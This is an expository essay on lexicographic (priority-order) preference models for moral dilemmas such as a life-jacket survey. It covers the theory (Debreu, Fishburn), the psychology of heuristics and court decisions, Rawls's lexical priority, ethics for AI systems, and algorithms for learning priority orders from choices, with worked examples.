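# Lexicographic preference models for moral dilemmas: learning them and what they can explain

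## What is a lexicographic preference model?

A lexicographic preference model describes a person as choosing between options by comparing them on one characteristic at a time, in a fixed order of importance. If the options differ on the most important characteristic, that difference determines the choice. If they tie, the person compares them on the next characteristic, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, and *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) compares the rule to the way a dictionary orders words. For example, "azure" comes before "baby" because a comes before b, and the z in "azure" doesn't affect the order.

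Marketing researchers have fitted such models to people's choices of computers and phones. Computer scientists have since fitted them to moral dilemmas, meaning choices in which helping one party means failing or harming another. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues gave survey participants a dilemma in which an aeroplane carrying several people is about to crash and only one life jacket is left. They described each person by seven features: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, chance of survival without the jacket, and the amount by which the jacket would raise that chance. A feature is a recorded property of an option, so a model built on these features cannot account for anything the researchers did not record, such as whether one of the passengers caused the crash.

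The basic question in such research is a pairwise comparison, such as which of two people should get the jacket. Longer rankings can be split into pairs, so a participant who ranks three people has answered three comparisons. A preference model takes the features of any two options and predicts which one the person would choose. Researchers usually fit the model to some of a person's answers and hold others back. Training accuracy is the share of the answers used for fitting that the model predicts correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for the held-back answers.

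### The definition

A lexicographic model consists of a priority order, which ranks the features from most to least important, and a direction for each feature, which specifies which values are better, such as younger over older or more dependents over fewer. To compare two options, the model uses only the highest-priority feature on which they differ, and it predicts the choice of the option with the better value on that feature. If the options have the same values on every feature, they tie.

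*On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) states the rule in this form for yes-or-no features. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues) treats it as the simplest kind of lexicographic preference tree. In these trees, the order of later features, and which of their values are preferred, may depend on the values of earlier features.

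The model allows only one direction per feature, so it can't represent someone who would save the middle-aged first, then children, then the old. Mohsin and colleagues exclude such patterns to keep the model simple.

The rule always produces a consistent ranking. If a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Take the highest feature on which the three are not all alike. On that feature, a must be at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c. Because the three are not all alike, at least one of these must be strictly better, so a beats c. The rule is defined for two people, but it can therefore pick a winner from any number.

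Psychologists know the same procedure as a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Their best-known version, take-the-best, concerns judgments such as which of two German cities is larger. A person using it goes through clues (does the city have a football team in the national league? is it a state capital?) in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a clue gives among the pairs of cities that differ on it. City sizes can be looked up, but in the life jacket case a preference model can only be checked against the person's own choices, so validity becomes the share of comparisons in which a feature points to the option the person chose.

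### Three people and one life jacket

Let three people be aboard, with three recorded features.

| | Age | Dependents | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | moderate problems |
| Ben | 34 | 3 | small problems |
| Carla | 34 | 3 | great |

Let the directions be younger over older, more dependents over fewer, and better health over worse. If the priority order is age, dependents, health, Ana ranks above both adults because she is younger. She has no dependents and the worst health of the three, but neither affects her ranking. Ben and Carla tie on age and dependents, so Carla ranks above Ben because she is healthier. The full ranking is Ana, Carla, Ben, so Ana gets the jacket.

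Swapping the top two features gives the order dependents, age, health. Ana now falls behind both adults on the first feature. Ben and Carla tie on dependents and age, and Carla is again ahead on health, so the ranking is Carla, Ben, Ana. The child has moved from first place to last, although the direction of every feature is the same. Two people who hold these two orders agree that youth and dependents both count in someone's favour, but they would give the jacket to different people, only because they disagree about which feature takes precedence.

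Both orders lead to the same choice between Ben and Carla, so a researcher who asked only about that pair could not tell which order a participant held. To find out, the researcher needs a pair like Ana and Ben, where the younger person has fewer dependents.

### The contrast with a weighted sum

The usual alternative is a weighted-sum model. It gives each option a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the option's feature values and the w's are weights, and predicts that the decision-maker will choose the option with the higher score. To see the difference, we can reduce the three features to yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: is the person a child, do they have dependents, and are they in great health? Ana becomes (1, 0, 0), Ben (0, 1, 0) and Carla (0, 1, 1).

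With weights 3, 2 and 2, Ana scores 3, Ben 2 and Carla 4. Being a child has the largest weight, but Carla gets the jacket because her dependents and her health together outweigh it. A model is compensatory if less important features can together outweigh a more important one, and noncompensatory if they never can. A lexicographic model is noncompensatory by construction.

But some weighted sums are noncompensatory too. If the weights are changed to 4, 2 and 1, Ana scores 4, Carla 3 and Ben 2, which is the ranking from the age-first order. If dependents get the 4 and being a child gets the 2, Carla scores 5, Ben 4 and Ana 2, which is the ranking from the dependents-first order.

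The match is exact for every possible pair because each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it, a condition given in Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*. Here 4 is greater than 2 + 1, and 2 is greater than 1. When two people differ, the one with a yes on the highest-ranked feature that separates them gains that feature's full weight. This is more than the other can gain from all the lower features combined, so the first person scores higher. The condition is also necessary. If some weight were no larger than the sum of those below it, a person with a yes on that feature alone would at best tie with a person who had a yes on all the lower ones, whereas the priority order would prefer the first person.

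The weights 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of a three-digit binary number. Schmitt and Martignon observe that comparing two yes-or-no profiles lexicographically is the same as comparing two binary numbers. Ana's profile is 100, Carla's is 011 and Ben's is 010. For seven features, the weights are 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the first weight is still larger than the sum of the others, which is 63.

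Features with more than two values need steeper weights. Kohli and Jedidi prove that, in general, the smallest step on a feature must add more to the score than the largest changes on all lower features combined. Suppose age comes in three bands (old 0, middle-aged 1, child 2), dependents run from 0 to 5, and health has four grades, scored 0 to 3. If health has a weight of 1, it can move the score by at most 3, so each dependent must count for more than 3 points, say 4. Dependents and health together can then move the score by at most 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, so each age band must count for more than 23, say 24. Ana now scores 49, Carla 39 and Ben 38. Clock time has the same structure, since 59 minutes and 59 seconds is less than an hour.

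Over yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2, 1 and 100, 10, 1 predict the same choice for every pair, so the choices can't show that a child's claim is worth "twice" that of someone with dependents. For this reason, Kohli and Jedidi caution against reading such weights as measures of how much the person cares.

When every feature has finitely many values, each lexicographic model is equivalent to a weighted sum with lopsided weights, so the best weighted sum matches at least as many of the answers used for fitting as the best priority order does. Testing whether it also predicts new answers better requires held-back data.

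### Debreu's result

In economics, a utility function is any function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. If there are finitely many options, such a function always exists, because one can number the options from worst to best. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, illustrate this with a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. A visitor wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 numbers the 2,000 seats from 1 to 2,000, from the visitor's least preferred to most preferred.

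The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that this fails when two or more features vary continuously, because no real-valued function, weighted sum or otherwise, can then represent a lexicographic preference. Osborne and Rubinstein give a short proof. Let each option be a pair (x, y), where x and y can be any numbers between 0 and 1, higher is better for both, and x has priority. Suppose that a utility function u represents this preference.

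1. For every x, the option (x, 1) beats (x, 0), because they tie on x and differ on y. So u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), and there is a stretch of the number line between the two.
2. If a is greater than b, then (a, 0) beats (b, 1), because x has priority. So the whole stretch belonging to a lies above the whole stretch belonging to b, and no two stretches overlap.
3. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, since there is a fraction between any two real numbers. Choosing one from each stretch assigns a different fraction to every x between 0 and 1.
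4. That is impossible. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no sequence can list them all, whereas a sequence can list all the fractions. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

Roughly, each value of the top feature needs its own interval on the number line to fit the values of the feature below it, and a continuous feature has too many values for each to get one. Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) show in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a utility function exists if and only if at most one feature has uncountably many levels and that feature, if there is one, comes last in the priority order.

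The preference is still coherent, since it ranks every pair of options without cycles, but a single number per option cannot represent it. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) proposed using a list of numbers instead, compared the way a dictionary orders words, and showed that such lists can represent any consistent ranking.

The theorem doesn't rule out a survey analysis either, because survey records are finite, with age in years, dependents in whole numbers and health in grades. But the precision of the records matters a great deal. If a researcher records age in decades, many pairs tie on age and the next feature often decides. If the researcher records it in days, almost no one ties, and a model that puts age first becomes in effect a model of age alone. It would give the jacket to the younger of two 34-year-olds born a day apart, however many dependents each has. Goswami, Mitra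 and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that the rule's rigidity is unreasonable mainly when the difference on the top feature is marginal, as it is here. Lexicographic semiorders, which treat small differences as ties, are one response.

### Fishburn's noncompensation condition

Debreu's theorem concerns what numbers can represent. Other researchers have studied what is distinctive about the choices themselves. Their central idea, stated in Fishburn's *Noncompensatory Preferences* (1976), is that a person's preference between two options depends only on which features each option is ahead on, not on how far ahead it is.

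One choice is between a 10-year-old without dependents and a 60-year-old with five. Another is between a 34-year-old with two dependents and a 35-year-old with three. In each pair, one person is younger and the other has more dependents, so under Fishburn's condition, anyone who saves the younger person in one pair must also do so in the other. A priority order satisfies this condition. A weighted sum that subtracts one point for each year of age and adds five for each dependent violates it, because it gives the jacket to the child in the first pair (−10 against −35) and to the 35-year-old in the second (−20 against −24).

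The condition also admits models that are not priority orders. Fishburn points out that a feature may outweigh each of two others separately and still lose to them jointly. This happens with weights of 3, 2 and 2 on yes-or-no features, which satisfy the condition because a yes can be ahead of a no by only one amount. Fishburn's condition is therefore weaker than the ordinary sense of "noncompensatory", in which lesser features can never outweigh a greater one.

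Fishburn proves that a preference that meets the condition must be lexicographic if the person can also rank all options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and if every feature has at least three levels that matter to the person. The ranking requirement is needed because some rules meet the condition but rank inconsistently. Suppose the jacket goes to whoever is ahead on more of the three features. Dana is 10, has no dependents and has small health problems. Eli is 30, with four dependents and moderate health problems. Finn is 50, with two dependents and great health. Dana beats Eli on age and health, Eli beats Finn on age and dependents, and Finn beats Dana on dependents and health. The result is a cycle, as sometimes happens in majority votes among three candidates.

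Fishburn's characterisation of lexicographic preferences, as Goswami and colleagues recount, rests on the same reasoning as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Arrow's theorem shows that any method of combining voters' rankings that meets a few mild conditions must make one voter a dictator. In Fishburn's result, features take the place of voters. The top feature determines the choice whenever the options differ on it, and the next feature does so when they tie on the top one. Fishburn called this a "hierarchy of dictators".

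### How many models there are

A lexicographic model consists only of an order of the features and a direction for each one, so the possible models are easy to count. With n features there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and 2ⁿ ways of assigning directions. Two features give 2 × 4 = 8 models, as Booth and colleagues report. The seven features of the life-jacket dilemma give 7! = 5,040 orders and 2⁷ = 128 sets of directions, or 5,040 × 128 = 645,120 models. A computer can try every one of them against a person's answers, and Mohsin and colleagues did so for each participant. Ten features would give about 3.7 billion models.

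Lexicographic models can represent only a tiny fraction of the preferences that a person might have. Three yes-or-no features distinguish eight kinds of people, which can be ranked without ties in 8! = 40,320 ways. Only 3! × 2³ = 48 of those rankings are lexicographic. If a person holds any of the other 40,272, a researcher can at best find the priority order that comes closest.

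## Why represent moral preferences by a priority order?

A priority order can match only a small share of the rankings a person might hold, so a researcher who fits one to moral choices needs a reason to start there. The literature offers three reasons, often without distinguishing them. First, people may in fact decide by going down a list of priorities. Second, morality itself may contain priorities, so that some considerations come before others whatever the amounts involved. Third, a priority order may be easier to read and check than other models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions generally. Mohsin and colleagues touch on all three reasons in one paragraph introducing the life jacket survey.

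Each claim could be true while the others are false. A hospital might publish a strict priority list because patients can check it, even if none of its doctors think that way and no philosopher defends it. A magistrate might decide on one fact alone and be wrong to do so.

### Take-the-best and the German cities

The claim about how people decide owes most to *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996), which presented take-the-best as a psychological theory of how people judge with little time and knowledge. It built on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option instead of calculating the best one. In this version, a recognition rule comes before any of the clues. A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one, and a person who has heard of neither guesses. A person who has heard of both stops at the first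 clue that separates the cities and never looks at the rest, or guesses if no clue separates them.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested how much this reduces accuracy. They used nine yes-or-no clues and the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Having a football team had a validity of 87%. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but this clue can decide only the 82 pairs that include Berlin. They then simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew from none to all of the clue values. They compared take-the-best with five methods that use every clue, including a simple count of each city's yeses and multiple regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a weighted sum.

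Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best picked the larger city in 65.8% of cases and regression in 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair, out of a possible 20. Two of the other weighted sums were right in only about 62% of cases because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of. The difference disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition rule to them.

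The contest showed that a rule that ignores most of the information can be as accurate as rules that use all of it. It gives weaker support for priority orders in particular, because a version of the rule that checked the clues in random order scored 64.7%. Using the right order improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and simply counting the yeses scored 65.6%.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein also programmed the simulated people to use take-the-best. For the contest, they assumed that real people use it too, and cited earlier experiments in support. Many of those experiments concern the recognition rule, which has no role in a survey that describes every passenger. They also restricted the theory to judgments from memory, where recalling each fact takes effort. In the life jacket survey, all seven features are on the screen, so stopping early saves much less effort.

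Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of someone in deep financial trouble who has two ways out, one of which involves killing a person. No sum of money may be enough to make up for the killing, and they suggest that moral values often work this way. The example makes it plausible that people rank a prohibition on killing above money, but it gives no reason to think that they also have a fixed order for age, dependents and health.

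### Moral behaviour as satisficing

Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, later argued that much moral behaviour comes from simple social heuristics. His main example is organ donation. Only about 12% of Germans and 28% of Americans had signed a donor card, while 99.9% of the French and Austrians were potential donors. French and Austrian law counts everyone as a donor unless they opt out, while German and American law mostly requires people to opt in. Gigerenzer argues that people in all four countries follow the same rule: if there is a default, do nothing about it. Information seems to matter little, since a Dutch campaign that sent 12 million letters to a population of 16 million had practically no effect.

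His other examples are copying what most of one's peers do, dividing things equally, and cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other person did last. None of these compares two options on a ranked list of features. He also thinks people switch heuristics to suit the situation. So one can accept his whole account of moral behaviour and still doubt that a single priority order describes anyone.

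Gigerenzer also asks whether results from hypothetical problems carry over to real situations, since hypothetical problems fix all the options and consequences in advance and real situations rarely do. This concern applies directly to dilemma surveys such as the life jacket survey, which even states each passenger's chance of survival as a percentage.

### Bail decisions in English courts

When an English court adjourns a case, the magistrates can release the defendant unconditionally, release them with conditions, or keep them in custody. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) reports three studies of this decision. They covered individual magistrates' decisions on hypothetical cases and the decisions of benches (panels of magistrates) on real ones.

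Dhami compared two weighted-sum models with the matching heuristic, a relative of take-the-best. The heuristic considers one defendant at a time, so it predicts a yes or no rather than a choice between two people. For each fact about a case, the researcher finds the value that was associated with punitive decisions, such as the prosecution's opposing bail. The researcher then ranks the facts by how often magistrates were punitive when that value was present. To predict a new decision, the heuristic checks the facts in that order, up to a set limit. It predicts conditional bail or custody as soon as it finds one of these values, and unconditional bail if it finds none.

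The matching heuristic described and predicted the magistrates' decisions better than either weighted sum, and it based each decision on a single fact. Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) reported the same advantage over a more complex model in two courts. The judges there mostly followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution or the previous bench, a practice Dhami called "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. In the thesis, some magistrates relied on facts outside the legal criteria for bail, but magistrates did not report being influenced by such facts.

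Researchers disagree about how far to trust the comparison. *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (Bröder, 2002) applied the procedure from an earlier paper by Dhami and Peter Ayton to simulated data and showed that the conclusions drawn from it were not valid. One problem was that the number of facts was adjustable for the heuristic, while the weighted sum had to include them all. The heuristic also had no advantage in another court. In 639 cases before two Israeli traffic judges, the best versions of the two kinds of model predicted harsh and lenient sentences about equally well, and neither was much more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Making the number of facts adjustable for the weighted sum did not improve its accuracy. It then used between six and nine facts on average, while the heuristic used fewer than two.

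Defendants may choose in a similar way. In *How do defendants choose their trial court?*, Dhami and Mandel (2013) gave 255 offenders a hypothetical choice between a lower and a higher court. A lexicographic model predicted their answers better than a utility-maximisation model did. But this choice concerns the defendant's own interests, so the bail decisions are a closer parallel to a moral dilemma.

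I would take the court studies as decent evidence that one or two facts can predict many professional decisions.

They are not evidence that the decisions were good, and Dhami concluded that the magistrates fell short of due process. A priority order fitted to someone's choices may likewise reflect a habit the person would reject.

### Do moral heuristics misfire?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argued in *Moral heuristics* that people use moral shortcuts that work well in general but sometimes produce mistaken and even absurd judgments, so moral intuitions should not serve as fixed points. In one of his examples, people chose between two cars. Drivers of the first have a 2% chance of dying in a serious accident. Drivers of the second have a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself kills them. Most people chose the first car, which nearly doubles their risk of death.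 They chose as if avoiding death from the safety device came first in a priority order and the total risk came second.

Several replies asked what makes such a judgment a mistake. *Cognitivism, controversy, and moral heuristics* (2005) points out that people who reject act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, may deny that Sunstein's examples are errors. Sunstein's *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics* (2005) answers that one can identify the errors without taking any contentious moral view. That is convincing for the air bags, because the drivers presumably want to survive and their choice makes this less likely, but it is much less convincing for the life jacket, because someone who always saves the younger person isn't failing at an aim that everyone shares.

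Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objected that Sunstein had a theory of errors but not of how moral judgment works when it works properly. He also defended the use of strange dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Cognitive scientists routinely use unfamiliar stimuli to uncover hidden structure, and he saw no reason to treat moral intuitions differently. Anyone who studies moral priorities with a dilemma about a crashing aeroplane has to accept at least part of this argument, despite Gigerenzer's doubts about hypothetical problems.

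Another reply, *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), distinguishes mental shortcuts from rules of duty, which people hold deliberately even if the rules began as gut reactions. Suppose two participants always give the jacket to the younger person. One looks at age because it is quick, and would answer differently after ten minutes' thought. The other has thought about it and believes children have the first claim. Their answers are identical, so their fitted models are too.

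Gigerenzer rejects Sunstein's standard for judging heuristics. He argues that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment in which someone uses it, and that maximising good outcomes can't be the standard where nobody knows all the options and consequences. But he doesn't claim that the heuristics people use are right. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, had already written that they explain behaviour and are not normative ideals. The claim that morality itself contains priorities therefore needs a separate argument.

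### Rawls on liberty and economic gains

The best-known such argument is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which proposes two principles for the basic institutions of a society. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off and attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to obtain. Rawls ranked the principles in what he called a lexical order. A society must satisfy the first before it turns to the second, so it may not trade a basic liberty for economic gains, however large. Under this order, a law that took the vote away from a minority would be unjust even if it made everyone in that minority richer.

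Rawls gave several reasons for ranking basic liberties above economic gains. If a theory has many principles and no ranking, people have to balance them by intuition, and they do this differently, so a fixed order settles some disputes that would otherwise have no answer. He also asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or religion. He thought that someone who might turn out to belong to a persecuted faith would not gamble their freedom of conscience for a higher income. He argued that additional wealth matters less to people compared with liberty as a society becomes richer, and that equal citizenship gives everyone a secure basis for self-respect, which ranking people by income cannot do.

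Rawls made an exception to the priority for very poor societies, which may limit some liberties if this is necessary to reach conditions in which everyone can exercise them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that the argument fails even in better conditions. People who don't know their own circumstances can't tell whether it would be worse to lose some political liberty or to be barred from trading it for a large material gain, so Hart saw no reason why they must choose the priority rule.

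Even if Rawls is right, his argument is hard to apply to the life jacket case. He noted that a lexical order makes sense only if the earlier principles make limited demands that a society can meet, since otherwise the later ones would never be used. A society can secure equal liberties and then move on to economics. But if age comes first and a survey records it in years, nearly every pair of passengers differs on it, so dependents and health hardly ever matter. Rawls's reasons for putting certain requirements on institutions before others don't support ranking people by one characteristic before another.

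### "Women and children first"

Mohsin and colleagues use the rule associated with the *Titanic* as their example of a moral priority order, and they gave every participant a question about four people modelled on its passengers. The rule is also useful because researchers can compare what people say should happen with what happened in real shipwrecks.

On the *Titanic*, 70% of the women and children survived, according to ASIS's *Every Man For Himself* (2012). The economists Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, studied 18 disasters involving more than 15,000 people and found that the *Titanic* was unusual. Overall, 17.8% of the women and 34.5% of the men survived. When the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994, the figures were 5.4% and 22%. gCaptain's *Catastrophe In The Heart Of The Sea* reported that captains and crew survived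 at a higher rate than passengers, and that children also did worse than men. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in such situations.

Survival rates are only indirect evidence of how people behaved. Physical strength, familiarity with the ship and position on board also affect who lives, so we can't infer from the figures that men pushed past women, only that no rule in women's favour was effective on most ships. Elinder and Erixson also found that captains had the power to enforce the norm, but giving the order didn't guarantee that women would be saved first. The news report *In shipwrecks, men more likely to survive* (2012) notes that British captains gave the order more often than others, yet women were at a larger disadvantage on British ships.

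The survey asks participants to choose as outside observers with nothing at stake, so they are more like a captain who gives the order than a passenger who has to obey it. The shipwrecks are therefore compatible with people endorsing "women and children first", but they are a reason not to assume that an endorsed priority order predicts what the same people would do on a sinking ship.

### Ethical principles as orderings over decisions

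The rules that people endorse may be the more relevant ones for designers of AI systems. *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, gives the example of a robot butler that should make dinner but should not cook the cat if the fridge is empty. Rossi treats an ethical theory as something that takes a situation and ranks the available actions, possibly leaving some of them incomparable. A person's preferences do much the same, so she suggested using or adapting for ethics the methods computer scientists already had for storing and reasoning with preferences. In one version, the moral ranking has priority and the owner's preferences count only where they are consistent with it, which makes a two-level priority order.

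Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, explain why a machine would need a compact model. The seven features of the life jacket survey, taken in whole numbers, allow about 19.6 million different passengers, too many to write out a ranking of them all. They suggest strict constraints for theories that forbid certain acts, sums of costs for utilitarianism, and networks of conditional statements ("with meat, red wine rather than white") for theories that are hard to express in numbers, but they don't single out lexicographic models. They also warn that a model unable to represent some orderings may only approximate the true ethical one. This warning applies especially to priority orders, which can represent very few of the possible rankings.

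One way to choose the ordering is to write it down in advance, which researchers call the top-down approach. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are a famous example. A robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, it must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, point out that the laws don't determine what a robot should do when it can protect a victim only by injuring the attacker. Both options break the first law, so ranking it above the others doesn't help. They think the choice of principles is a bigger problem, because moral theorists disagree about which ones to write down. Rossi thinks that rules written in advance work only in very narrow domains.

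The bottom-up approach learns the ordering from people's judgments, which avoids picking a theory. But Rossi notes that a system trained on human behaviour could miss basic ethical principles. Loreggia and colleagues add that such a system will reproduce any bias in the data and may be unable to explain its verdicts.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a mixed approach for kidney transplants. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for one. Researchers first survey people about which features they consider morally relevant, then train a model on judgments about patients described by those features. Many respondents wanted transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crimes and behaviour that had caused the kidney disease, which most centres did not consider.

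The life jacket study is also a mixture. Mohsin and colleagues chose the seven features and the lexicographic form, and the participants' answers determined the order and the directions. The result can look exactly like a rule that a philosopher or a captain might have written, but it is tested differently. Rejecting Rawls's ordering requires finding a fault in his reasons, whereas a learned ordering fails only if it predicts the participants' choices badly. If most participants favoured passengers with high incomes, an accurate model would reproduce that preference, and someone would have to decide on other grounds whether income should count.

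## How is a priority order learned from a person's choices?

A researcher learns a priority order by looking for the order and directions that reproduce as many of a person's answers as possible. The methods differ in how thoroughly they search and how they treat conflicting answers.

A small example shows the differences. A participant compared six pairs of passengers described by youth, number of dependents and health. For each pair, the table records whether the passenger who got the jacket was ahead of the other (+), behind (−) or level (0) on each feature. Being ahead means being younger, having more dependents or being healthier.

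| Answer | Youth | Dependents | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | + | − |
| 4 | 0 | + | − |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | + |
| 6 | + | + | + |

In answer 1, the participant saved the younger person, although the other person had more dependents and better health. The signs don't show how much younger the saved person was, but a priority order doesn't use the size of the difference.

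### Trying every order

The most direct method is to score every possible model against the answers and keep the best. Three yes-or-no features allow 48 models, and only one of them fits all six answers: younger first, then more dependents, then better health. Dependents can't come first, because the participant chose the person with fewer in answers 1 and 2 and the person with more in answers 3, 4 and 6. Health can't come first for a similar reason. Youth must therefore come first, and it decides answers 1, 2 and 6. Answer 5 shows that the participant prefers the healthier person when all else is equal, so dependents must rank above health to explain answers 3 and 4.

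Mohsin and colleagues ran this search on the life jacket survey. Each of the 673 participants chose between two people twelve times, ranked three people four times and ranked four people once, which gives 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 pairwise comparisons. Testing 645,120 models on 30 comparisons takes about 19 million checks per participant, or about 13 billion for the whole survey, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

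A shortcut gives the same result. The mistakes a feature causes at a given place in the order depend on which features come before it, but not on the order of those earlier features. A computer can therefore find the best order for each small set of top features and build up to larger sets. Seven features have only 128 such sets, and twenty have about a million. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, credit an exact method like this, for small problems, to a 2007 paper by Yee and colleagues.

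### Ranking the features once by validity

Take-the-best avoids the search by ordering the features by their validity, computed once over all the answers. If a feature's direction is unknown, a researcher can compute the validity of both directions and keep the direction with the higher validity.

In the example, youth differs in three answers and the younger person won each time, so "younger first" has a validity of 100%. Dependents differ in five answers, and the person with more dependents won three of them, which gives 60%. Health also differs in five answers, but the sicker person won three, so the learned rule is "sicker first", also at 60%. Whichever of these two tied features ranks higher, the learned order gets five of the six answers right and fails on answer 5, the only one in which health was the deciding feature.

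The participant chose the sicker person three times, but did so because that person was younger (answer 1) or had more dependents (answers 3 and 4). Take-the-best still counts these choices as evidence about health, so someone who read the learned rule would conclude that this participant favours the sick, when the opposite is true.

Knowing the directions in advance would solve the problem here, but not in general. Schmitt and Martignon give a counterexample with four comparisons, which in the table's notation are (0, +, −), (+, −, 0), (+, −, +) and (0, +, +). The validities are 100% for youth, 50% for dependents and 67% for health, so take-the-best ranks health above dependents and gets the first comparison wrong. The order youth, dependents, health gets all four right.

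### Recomputing validity after each step

The remedy is to judge each feature only on the comparisons that higher-priority features leave undecided. This is how it works in the six-answer example.

1. Youth has the highest validity, so it goes first. It decides answers 1, 2 and 6, and the method sets them aside.
2. Among answers 3, 4 and 5, "more dependents" is right both times that dependents differ, while "sicker" is right in two cases out of three. Dependents go second and decide answers 3 and 4.
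3. Only answer 5 is left, and in it the healthier person won. Health goes last, with the direction "healthier first".

The result fits all six answers. Computer scientists call this kind of method greedy because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it.

If any order fits all the answers, the greedy method will find one that does. The top feature of such an order never points to the wrong person, so at least one feature has a validity of 100%. The method may pick a different feature with 100% validity, but that feature also decides its comparisons correctly, and the original order still fits the comparisons that remain. The same reasoning then applies at the next step. Schmitt and Martignon proved this for known directions, and Booth and colleagues extended it to directions that the method has to learn.

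### One contradictory answer

Suppose that the participant gives a seventh answer, (−, +, 0), and saves an older person with more dependents over a younger one in equal health. This is answer 2 with the signs reversed. In any priority order, the same feature decides both answers, so the order predicts exactly one of them correctly. The best possible score is therefore six out of seven.

A participant who weighs the amounts could give both answers every time, without changing their mind, if the age gap was large in answer 2 and small in answer 7. Under the priority order, one answer has to count as an error, whether it was a slip or a considered trade-off.

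With seven answers, "younger first" has a validity of 75%, "more dependents" 67% and "sicker first" 60%. Ranking them once by validity gives an order that gets five answers right. With recomputing, "younger first" still comes first, but the four answers it decides (one of them wrongly) are then set aside, and the other two are ranked by their validity on the remaining three. The resulting order gets six answers right, which is the maximum.

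The greedy method that Booth and colleagues describe copes less well, because it accepts only a feature that makes no mistakes. After the seventh answer there is no such feature, so the method stops at the first step and reports failure. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that it is very sensitive to errors.

The version in Schmitt and Martignon always returns an order, because it picks the feature with the fewest mistakes. But counting mistakes is different from computing validity, and it can produce a very bad order. One of their constructions has six comparisons. One feature differs in all six and predicts four correctly. Four other features each differ in only one comparison and predict it incorrectly. The method ranks those four above the useful feature, because each makes one mistake rather than two, and it gets all six comparisons wrong. Picking by validity would avoid this error, since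 the useful feature has a validity of 67% and the other four have 0%. Schmitt and Martignon prove that their method never makes more than *n* times as many errors as the best order, where *n* is the number of features, and that for some data it makes at least *n*/2 times as many.

### Lex Learning

Mohsin and colleagues used a randomised greedy method, which they call Lex Learning. At each step, it computes the validity of every remaining feature in both directions, then draws one feature-direction pair with probability proportional to its validity. They run the procedure repeatedly and keep the order with the highest training accuracy. Because the draws are random, some runs may avoid a first choice that looks good but leads to a poor order.

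The draws are more random than this description suggests. The validities of a feature's two directions add up to 100%, so every feature that still differs in some comparison is equally likely to be drawn next. The person's answers affect only which direction is drawn with it. With the seven answers above, the first draw gives "younger first" with a probability of 25%, "more dependents" 22%, "sicker first" 20%, and the three opposite directions 33% in total.

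One run has a one-in-eight chance of finding the best order, and thirty runs have a 98% chance of finding it at least once. With seven features, a run in effect shuffles the features, so success depends mostly on repeating the run. Repetition was enough in the survey, where the average training accuracy came within two percentage points of that of exhaustive search.

The procedure as printed also removes only the comparisons that the new feature decides correctly. The ones it decides wrongly stay in the data, although no later feature can change their outcome. Schmitt and Martignon's method removes every decided comparison for this reason.

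The difference can change which rule ranks second. Suppose the seventh answer is (−, −, −) instead, meaning the participant saves someone who is older, has fewer dependents and is sicker. "Younger first" still has the highest validity, but it mispredicts this answer. If the method removes all decided comparisons, "more dependents" is right in two cases out of two. If the mispredicted answer stays in, "more dependents" is right in two out of three and "sicker first" in three out of four.

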